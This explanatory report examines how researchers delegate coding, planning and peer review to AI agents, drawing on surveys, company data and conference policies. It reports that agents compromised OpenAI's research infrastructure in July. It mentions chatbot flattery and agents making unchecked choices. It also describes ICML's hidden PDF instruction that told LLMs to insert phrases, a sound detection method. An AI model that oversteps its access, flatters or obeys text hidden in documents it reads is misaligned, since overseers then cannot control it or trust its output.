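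The results are compatible if experienced developers use AI less often but give it larger jobs. A junior developer who asks for help with every function uses AI constantly and still writes much of the code herself. JetBrains found signs of this. Juniors wrote an average of 44% of their code with AI assistance, compared with 36% for seniors. The surveys were also a year apart, and agents had improved a lot by 2026. Senior developers may have been more interested in tools that could take over a whole task than in autocomplete and chatbots.

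Senior developers delegate more, but they don't seem to do so because they think more highly of AI. In JetBrains' later report, 47% of developers with at least 16 years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 60% of those with one or two years. In Anthropic's user survey, people also estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do. Estimates from those with at least 15 years' experience were about 10 percentage points lower than estimates from those in their first year.

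Experienced developers may delegate more because they are better at directing and checking the work. JetBrains reports that they were more likely to give agents project context, guidelines, specifications and ways to verify the result. Like the expert users in Anthropic's session study, they may make many of the planning decisions before the agent starts writing. Other possible explanations include better access to expensive tools and more freedom to choose how they work.

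How much people delegate also varies widely with the tool they use. In JetBrains' survey, agents generated over 80% of the code for 42% of developers who mainly used OpenAI's Codex, compared with 32% for Claude Code, 28% for Cursor and 13% for GitHub Copilot. People who want to delegate a lot will tend to choose tools designed for it, so these differences can't show how much the tools themselves matter.

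Anthropic's usage data is slightly better evidence on this point, because Anthropic compared similar outputs from different products. A classifier rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decided for itself. When the output was a script or other code, the average rating was 0.53 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Across all conversations the difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The gap shrank to 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. An engineer may therefore delegate more decisions after switching from a chatbot to a coding agent, even if her views about delegation stay the same. But people who choose Claude Code may differ from people who choose chat, and a model assigned the ratings.

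How much developers delegate also varies with the kind of software they write. JetBrains found that agents generated an average of 54 to 55% of the code for developers who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in web services. Developers working in C and C++, which are common in operating systems and embedded devices, wrote 38% of their code without any AI. Python, the main language of AI research, and Java were in the middle, with agents generating 48 to 51% of the code. However, many Python developers don't work on AI, and researchers may delegate differently from other programmers. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 28% of academic researchers used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers and 52% of software architects. These groups were small parts of a sample of 1,100, and the researchers could have been in any field.

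## Which parts of research do OpenAI's researchers give to agents?

OpenAI's researchers use agents mostly to write code, and increasingly to solve technical problems and watch training runs. Very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. The evidence comes from two reports OpenAI published about its own research staff, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) and an expanded update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026).

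Unlike most developer surveys, the reports cover people who build frontier AI models. But OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Sessions from an engineer who maintains computing clusters therefore make the organisation's agent use look more like coding, even if its scientists use agents for other work.

### What the agents work on

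For the September report, OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It measured the output in tokens, the pieces of text (often a short word or part of one) that a model reads and writes.

Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Code was still by far the largest, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. OpenAI said high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction of agent output tokens".

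Some evidence for the growth in technical help doesn't depend on sorting tokens. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Better infrastructure could explain part of the decline, but OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

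Troubleshooting often involves working out what a result means, as well as carrying out a fix. A researcher whose experiment keeps failing needs to know whether the cause is a faulty setting or a bad idea. A colleague at office hours might have told her that the experiment wasn't worth fixing, but an agent she has asked to fix it may do so without raising that possibility.

### Why planning looks so small

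Token counts make planning look small because a plan is much shorter than the work that follows from it. In the benchmark investigation, an agent might need 300 tokens to recommend testing the saved checkpoints, then 60,000 to write the script, run it and fix its errors. Planning would be 0.5% of the output even if the researcher had let the agent choose the method entirely.

A "minimal fraction" of total use can still grow rapidly in absolute terms. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on how people use Codex, the company's coding agent, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If 1% of those tokens had concerned planning in both months, the amount of planning text would also have grown more than 50-fold. That wouldn't prove that researchers had delegated 50 times as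 many decisions, since agents have also become wordier.

Heavy users also dominate any total measured in tokens. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. If nine people used $600 each and a tenth used $7,000, the tenth would account for 56% of the total. If that person ran large batches of experiments, the group's figures would mostly reflect that work.

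Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced business use of ChatGPT inside OpenAI, so a count of coding-agent tokens probably misses less of the planning researchers do in ordinary ChatGPT conversations than one might expect. Planning done during other work is harder to account for. For example, an agent asked to build a dataset has to decide which documents to leave out, but a classifier could reasonably label all of its output as code.

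The small share of planning tokens therefore doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions in coding sessions. Anthropic counted decisions rather than tokens, and its category included choosing an approach to a task and deciding when the task was finished. OpenAI's category seems to be closer to setting research priorities. The token count is weak evidence that agents do little of that work, though the claim is plausible.

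### What 3.1 agent-workdays measure

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

This measures how long agents work. An agent that watches a training run for 16 hours overnight adds two agent-workdays, even if it has nothing to decide. An agent that takes one minute to persuade a researcher to abandon her project adds about one five-hundredth of an agent-workday.

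By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, weekends included, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about 11 times as much as in May. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, it comes to about 8 per workday, so the increase since August may be larger than it looks.

Volume affects judgment indirectly, by limiting how much attention a researcher can give each agent. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at some point, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. A researcher who kept 16 agents busy through an eight-hour day could give each at most half an hour, so she would have to accept many of their smaller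 decisions without looking at them.

### The "research intern" and the decisions people keep

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By this definition, the intern's job is mostly execution. Someone else has to turn a vague worry, such as "the new model seems worse at long problems", into a well-defined task, and much of the judgment in research goes into that step. The intern would still make some decisions, because a task that takes a person several days will raise questions that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also meant to work under human supervision.

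OpenAI says that its staff still choose what the research should focus on, pick out the results and ideas worth following up, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. The report's usage data can't confirm most of this.

The claim about pausing has the best support, because OpenAI described specific cases. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, over possible cyber capabilities. Computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, though increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. People evidently could stop particular work, even if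 total training hardly changed.

OpenAI's statement that people judge which results to pursue is harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which OpenAI links to both Codex and a larger supply of computing power. Suppose an agent runs 40 experiments and writes a summary that recommends following up three. OpenAI's statement would be true of a researcher who picks one of the three, even though the agent has rejected 37 results that she may never look at.

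### How often agents finish the job alone

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, according to the September report. But over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

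The November update concentrates on tasks that agents completed "on their own", in OpenAI's words.

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but most tasks of either length still needed help or failed. The results also fall well short of what "intern" implies, since a task of a few days is several times longer than any in the table. The two claims can both be true, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition includes no required success rate.

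The September and November figures shouldn't be joined into one trend, because OpenAI updated its methodology between the reports, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay comparing forecasts of AI progress with company data. Definitions can change such figures considerably. Suppose agents finish 60 of 100 tasks, 31 of them after a person intervened. The success rate is 60% if those 31 count as successes and 29% if they don't.

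#### Results by type of work

The agents' success rate varied widely by type of task. The November update gives some of the rates, and the Russian article gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Type of work | Completed autonomously |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
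| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run a finished model for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. This probably overstates the failure rate, because agents may have completed some of those tasks with help.

The rates don't closely follow the distinction between execution and judgment. Writing inference code is mostly execution, since someone has usually decided what the system must do, yet it has the lowest rate. Building an evaluation environment takes more judgment, because it involves deciding what counts as a good answer, but its rate is almost as low. Both are substantial engineering tasks, which may be enough to explain the low rates.

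The 79% success rate for monitoring is also hard to interpret, because most training runs may give the agent nothing difficult to judge. If 75 of 100 runs went smoothly, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75 times and miss every problem. OpenAI's agents are presumably better than that, but an overall success rate doesn't show how well they handle the few cases where judgment matters most.

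#### What else could raise the success rate

Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This effect could be large because agents' completion rates differ between types of work. Suppose agents never improved, and always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If researchers gave them 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks in March, they would complete about 36 of the 100. If researchers gave them 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks in October, they would complete about 57.

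This is a realistic possibility because monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably between January and August. OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, which reduces the problem, but the mix of tasks could still have changed within each length. Researchers who came to trust the agents may also have started giving them harder problems, so the success rates could instead understate how much the agents improved. Running a fixed set of past tasks again with each new model would separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks.

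The success rates also leave out much of the work that depends most on judgment. In the September report, OpenAI measured success only on tasks with a "ground truth outcome", meaning an independent sign of whether the work succeeded, and excluded tasks where the classifier was uncertain. Running a repaired program shows whether the repair worked, but it may take months to learn whether a suggestion to drop a line of research was right, and by then nobody will connect the outcome with the session it came from.

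Naam says benchmarks favour neat tasks over messy ones, unlike the company data. He is right that OpenAI's data is closer to real work, but counting only tasks with a clear outcome introduces some of the same bias. Using the November data, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted the figure upwards for tool errors and ambiguous or impossible requests. If he is roughly right, agents fail one in five tasks even at that length, and researchers have good reason to check almost everything longer.

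#### What an intervention may be

The September finding was that people intervened in over half of the successful long tasks. Whether this is evidence that they kept control depends on what they did. A researcher may correct a mistake, supply a password, or change her mind about what she wants after seeing the first results. Only the correction clearly means that the agent was doing badly. Changing her mind is an exercise of judgment, but she would have done it even if the agent had worked perfectly.

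Longer tasks also give people more chances to step in, so the share of tasks in which they intervene would rise with length even if longer tasks were no harder per hour. For example, if a researcher has an 11% chance of intervening for each hour a task would take a human, she will intervene at least once in about 30% of three-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks.

A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Researchers who run more agents at once have less time to watch each one, so more tasks will finish without an intervention even if the agents haven't improved. Checking the outcome catches obvious failures, but an agent can pass every test and still have made a choice the researcher would have objected to, such as evaluating a model on only the shorter problems.

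OpenAI rated its own agents throughout. It set the goal for the research intern, defined the term and announced that it had met the goal, based on its own measurements. Fortune (2026) points out that the September post appeared under the company's name, with no individual author. OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits if agents look capable, but it also has reasons to assure the public that people remain in charge. The less flattering results, such as 25% for inference code, are easier to believe because they don't help OpenAI sell anything. Outsiders would still need to check a sample of the classifier's ratings before relying on the exact percentages.

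### Where the ideas came from

For the November update, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Their answers are more direct evidence about judgment than the token counts are. According to Infobae, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said that people came up with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that models only helped implement them.

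Pre-training researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released the same day as the update, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training, still credited people with every idea they named for either model.

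This is a real change within a few months, though the evidence is a few people's recollections of one part of the work. If Codex lists ten possible changes and the researcher recognises that the seventh will work, it is unclear whom to credit, as with the shared decisions in Anthropic's session study. Either way, the researcher has shared the search for ideas but still decides which to use.

Staff still thought they were better than the agents at making that decision. They told OpenAI that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", low-quality work that someone has to review closely before using it at a larger scale. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they considered themselves better at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

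The same researchers valued the agents very highly. Infobae reports that in one small poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. When asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's supply. The choices were hypothetical, so the percentages are probably rough. Researchers can value agents highly for execution alone, so these answers are consistent with the complaints about taste.

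How long people will keep choosing which ideas to pursue depends partly on whether they stay better at it than agents. One pre-training researcher thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

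## What do AI researchers more widely delegate, from ideas to peer review?

In surveys, researchers say they use AI mostly to polish their writing and find information, and are warier of letting it shape their ideas or analyse their data. Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, may be an exception, because AI seems to have written a substantial share of the reviews at one leading AI conference in late 2025. That doesn't prove AI also decided what those reviews concluded.

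### Code, writing and ideas in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) summarises the Epoch AI interviews mentioned earlier, in which Owen spoke to eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities. All of them found coding and debugging time-consuming, even those senior enough to do a lot of planning. Forming hypotheses and planning research mattered just as much but seemed to take far less time.

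The interviewees disagreed about how much time AI would save them. Owen asked them to imagine an AI that could replace one component of a language model with a more efficient variant, then retrain and test the model. One said it would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Two expected that within five years agents would run experiments from plain-language instructions, two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. Based on OpenAI's 2026 figures, the two most optimistic forecasts look closest to right, at least for engineering.

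One participant pointed out that when an agent reports that a new model design failed, the researcher still has to decide whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.

We learn more from the interviews about how researchers divided their work than about what they had already handed over. The best early source on what researchers had handed over is *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a survey answered by 816 published authors between November 2023 and April 2024. Of these, 81% had used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, somewhere in their research.

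About 49% of respondents used LLMs at least occasionally to find information, and 45% to edit text. Most never used them to clean or analyse data (69%) or to generate data (73%). The survey's six main categories didn't include coding or experiment design, though some respondents mentioned programming in their comments.

These percentages cover all disciplines. Computer scientists made up 40% of the respondents who gave their field, and Liao and colleagues didn't find that they used LLMs more than other researchers, so the overall figures are a reasonable guide to computer science at the time. But AI researchers are only part of that field. More than 107,000 invitations produced 816 usable responses, so people with strong views about LLMs may be overrepresented.

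Liao and colleagues also asked how acceptable each use would be if LLMs stopped making things up and always credited copyrighted text to its source. Even then, respondents rated ideas and framing only 2.9 out of 5 on average, and data cleaning and analysis 2.96. Every other use scored at least 3.4. Software engineers seemed reluctant to delegate coding mainly because the tools were unreliable, but a more reliable model wouldn't fully remove these researchers' reservations. However, hypothetical models are hard to judge, and some respondents may have been thinking of the chatbots of 2024.

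Some respondents were happy to use LLMs for ideas. One argued that brainstorming is safe because a bad suggestion can't mislead someone who knows the field. In this approach, AI proposes ideas and the researcher chooses among them.

People's use of LLMs correlated more strongly with the benefits they saw (0.62) than with their views on risk or ethics (each about 0.4 in absolute value). If that pattern has held, researchers may have delegated more as models became more useful, even if their ethical reservations stayed the same.

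### What AI researchers reported in 2025

For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They asked about the prospect of AI automating AI research, which is a different question from who makes the decisions now.

The organisers of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, asked AI researchers about their own likely use of LLMs, though only for reviewing. They sent two anonymous surveys to reviewers from the 2025 conference and received 150 replies to the first and 74 to the second (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*).

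About 70% said they were likely or very likely to use LLMs to polish text they had written. Clarifying concepts and searching for related work came next. Researchers in all fields had favoured much the same uses two years earlier. About 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing.

Conference papers provide some evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the roughly 19,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026. According to *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), people had written most of the text in 61% of the papers, and AI had generated more than half of the text in 9%.

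Papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores. Emi suggests that the researchers may have used AI to take shortcuts throughout their work. Alternatively, researchers with weaker results or less time may have relied on AI more. The text of a paper also can't show whether AI chose the hypothesis, designed the experiment or interpreted the results.

Disclosure rules may eventually provide better evidence. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section on their AI use. It also lists common research subtasks, with the need to disclose AI use in each. If authors answered honestly, these sections would distinguish help with ideas or proofs from help with prose in thousands of AI papers. But authors who let AI choose their hypothesis might not say so, for fear that reviewers would think less of the work. Other conferences may collect less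 information. In 2025, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, didn't require authors to declare AI they used only for writing, editing or formatting.

### Peer review as a delegated judgment

In the tasks above, researchers can delegate the labour but keep the judgment. This is harder in peer review, because the reviewer's main job is to judge whether a paper's claims are new, whether the experiments support them and whether they matter. At ICLR 2025, each paper had about four reviewers, who wrote comments and scored it from 1 to 10.

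A reviewer can delegate to different degrees. She might ask a chatbot to explain a theorem, ask it for possible weaknesses and pick the convincing ones, have it write a review that she then corrects, or submit its review without reading it.

Anthropic's engineers preferred to delegate tasks that took less effort to check than to do. Peer review doesn't fit that description well. As Emi notes, the economist Alex Imas has argued that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. A reviewer who delegates the whole review will therefore save much time only if she doesn't check it properly.

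### Estimating how much review text AI wrote

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the review text at AI conferences came substantially from LLMs. Its method estimates the share for a whole conference without trying to identify which reviews contain LLM text.

They began with reviews from before ChatGPT's release, which they could assume people had written. They then had an LLM review papers under the same instructions that human reviewers had received, and measured how often each adjective appeared in the two sets. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a sentence *x* in human reviews and *Q*(*x*) its probability in AI reviews. If a fraction α of sentences comes from AI, the probability of *x* in the mixed collection is

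(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*).

Liang and colleagues chose the value of α that made the actual reviews most likely.

For example, suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 30 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences at a new conference, α is (4 − 1)/(30 − 1), or about 10%. The real method combines evidence from many adjectives. In actual ICLR reviews, "commendable" became almost ten times as common after ChatGPT's release, and "meticulous" almost 35 times as common.

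| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | First estimate after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robot learning) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | No data | 16.9% |

The estimates for the period before ChatGPT should have been close to zero, so they indicate roughly how large the error is. Liang and colleagues also tested mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. The increases are therefore too large to dismiss as noise. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase.

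These estimates are percentages of sentences, so 10% could mean that AI wrote a tenth of the reviews entirely or a tenth of every review. The method also doesn't show who thought of the criticisms. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the grammar and typos in human reviews, the estimate barely rose. But when they reduced human reviews to short outlines and had an LLM expand them, the method counted the results as AI text. A reviewer who found every flaw herself and asked ChatGPT to write up her notes would therefore add about as much to the estimate as one who had ChatGPT write the review without reading the paper. Liang and colleagues don't believe that many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews.

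Some patterns suggest that reviewers used AI for more than wording. Estimated AI use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and in reviews by people who replied less to authors or rated their own confidence low. It was lower in reviews that cited other research. Reviewers who were short of time or unsure of the subject had good reason to want help with the assessment itself, but a rushed reviewer might also write hasty notes and have ChatGPT turn them into paragraphs.

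### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Pangram's detector, by contrast, classifies individual reviews as fully human-written, AI-edited to one of three degrees, or fully AI-generated. Emi reports that 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated, and that over half had some AI involvement. He puts the total at 70,000 reviews, though 15,899 is 21% of about 76,000.

To measure false alarms, Pangram ran the detector on reviews from 2022. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Even at the 1 in 10,000 rate, the detector would mislabel only about eight of 76,000 reviews, so human prose that happens to sound like AI can't explain the result.

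The boundary between heavily edited and fully generated reviews is less certain. The 2022 reviews predate ChatGPT, so they can't be used to measure how often the detector confuses the two. If a reviewer has an LLM turn her notes into polished paragraphs, little of her wording may survive. Pangram also benefits commercially if conferences think they need a detector, although its ICLR results are public for others to examine.

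AI use almost certainly grew between the 10.6% that Liang and colleagues estimated for ICLR 2024 and Pangram's 21%, but these figures don't show by how much. Pangram's figure is a share of reviews, while the earlier one is a share of sentences, and the thresholds differ.

Emi argues that reviewers outsourced their judgment as well as their writing. His evidence is that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He says the scores should have been the same if reviewers had only used AI to express their own opinions. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives the averages as roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones.

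This is suggestive, since chatbots tend to flatter. But the comparison is valid only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise have scored papers like everyone else. Less confident reviewers may be both more generous and more likely to ask for help. Equal averages wouldn't have shown that reviewers made their own judgments either, because an LLM could determine the scores and still be as strict as people on average. Comparing AI-written and human reviews of the same paper would help, as would asking reviewers to record a score before they use AI.

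Even if AI caused the entire difference, one AI-generated review among four would raise a paper's average score by less than 0.1, which would matter only for papers close to the acceptance threshold. A more serious problem may be that authors receive criticisms nobody has thought through and spend weeks answering them.

### Where the conferences draw the line

ICML's rules come closest to separating judgment from other help. Its 2026 conference had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned them from using LLMs. Policy B let them use LLMs to understand a paper, find related work and polish the final text, but prohibited "Delegation of judgement and critique". Under Policy B, reviewers couldn't ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors.

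Policy B therefore lets a reviewer use AI to inform herself but not to propose criticisms, even if she chooses among them. It also bans asking AI to summarize the paper, which makes sense if deciding what is important in a paper is part of judging it. In ICML's suggested workflow, the reviewer writes her summary, criticisms and verdict without the LLM, then uses it to polish them.

The organisers chose two policies because reviewers disagreed. In their second survey, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban as reviewers, while about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would have required a ban for their own papers, though with only 74 respondents, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

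Policy B lets reviewers polish their text with an LLM, which makes it hard to enforce. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the conference therefore can't rely on some detection tools to catch violations. A permitted review may look the same as a prohibited one, because AI wrote the final sentences of both.

ICLR has tried to deal with this by asking reviewers for more information. Its 2026 rules required people to disclose any use of LLMs and held them responsible for the content. ICLR (2025) restated those rules in November, after complaints about poor AI-generated reviews. The 2027 rules also require reviewers to submit an initial report written without AI. If reviewers then polish the report with an LLM, the conference asks for everything they typed into the LLM. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the initial report and the final review as misrepresentation, and may reject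 all of the reviewer's own papers.

This design is sensible because it records the reviewer's assessment before AI rewrites it. It would catch a reviewer whose brief, positive notes AI had turned into a long list of objections. But a reviewer could still ask a chatbot what was wrong with the paper and paraphrase its answer in the initial report. A detector or a comparison of the two versions probably wouldn't reveal that.

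For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM. In 2026 it is running an experiment that randomly assigns participating reviewers to review each paper unassisted, with an LLM they can use freely, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. NeurIPS built the LLM into the reviewing website, so researchers may be able to study the conversations as well as the finished reviews. The conference's evaluations and datasets track has its own policy on LLMs and agents in reviewing.

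For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a pilot that added an AI review to the two human reviews each paper received in the first phase. AAAI told reviewers that the AI review would contain no ratings or recommendations and that people would make all the decisions. It also planned to have AI summarize the reviewers' discussions. Because the AI review is official, everyone knows which opinion came from a machine. But it can still influence the decision without a rating, for example if the human reviewers adopt an objection from it.

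### Catching reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 enforced Policy A. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission that human readers wouldn't see but that told LLMs to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by accident. People also checked every flagged review.

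They found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these people, 51 had used them in more than half of their reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers as a penalty. One version of the announcement links the rejections to all 506 reviewers, but another, also by Agarwal and colleagues, links them to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", who were authors nominated to review in return for a submission. The second version fits the rule better, since only reciprocal reviewers risked having their papers rejected.

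The true rate of violations was probably well above 1%. News of the trap was public for almost the whole review period, so careful reviewers could avoid it, and LLMs sometimes ignored the hidden instruction. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some AI help. Pangram's 21% does not conflict with this, because it counts AI-generated text by any reviewer at a conference with different rules.

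The hidden phrases are better evidence of delegated judgment than AI-sounding prose is. A reviewer who pasted only her own draft into a chatbot for polishing wouldn't set off the trap, because the chatbot would never see the PDF. A reviewer who did set it off had given the LLM the paper and used text it produced, though she might also have supplied her own criticisms. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the flagged reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews.

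### When AI advises the reviewer

The best experimental evidence comes from a trial at ICLR 2025 that tested whether AI feedback could improve reviews written by people (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). Submissions to the conference rose 47% in 2024 and another 61% in 2025, and authors across the field were complaining of short, vague reviews.

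Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. The AI gave feedback on none of the reviews in one group, half in another, and all in the third. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It sent private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The system didn't receive the reviewer's scores, and its designers didn't intend it to add new criticisms.

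Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. If we include reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good, the update rate was at least 22%, still more than twice the control group's rate. Reviewers who made changes after feedback added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose those cases from reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result may not apply to all revised reviews.

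The AI feedback clearly changed how people wrote their reviews, but it had little measurable effect on verdicts. Average scores changed by similar amounts in both groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for the about 7,700 papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the about 3,850 papers with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from a very slight fall in acceptance to a rise of about three percentage points.

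Even in this cautious design, some of the AI's ideas entered the reviews. One reviewer had criticized a paper for testing its method only on image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise. The reviewer added these questions almost word for word, so the AI's suggestion determined what the authors would have to answer. ICML's Policy B later forbade reviewers from asking an LLM for such questions.

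In another case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already included results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The new question was more specific, but it may have created extra work for authors who had already answered the original one.

Thakkar and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that wrote the feedback, to judge whether reviewers had adopted each suggestion. It counted 12,222 of 18,322 suggestions as adopted in the updated reviews. The researchers validated this grading method, but the total depends on what counts as adoption. They list the Llama exchange as an example of adoption, even though the reviewer never said whether the existing results had answered the question. One trial can't show how often AI researchers use models to grade their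 results, but Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same practice for much of their evidence about what people delegate.

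## How accurately do people report their own use of AI?

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, even after many hours of using it. It is less clear whether they also misjudge how many decisions it makes, because researchers have checked reports of time saved against measurements but may never have done the same for decisions. The accuracy of these reports matters because most of the evidence about delegation outside the largest AI companies comes from surveys and interviews.

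### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR ran the best test of reported time savings in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their normal work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

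| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed about 80, but the actual figure was 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. But even at the low end, AI slowed the developers down, though they believed it had sped them up.

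Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would change the time the tasks took.

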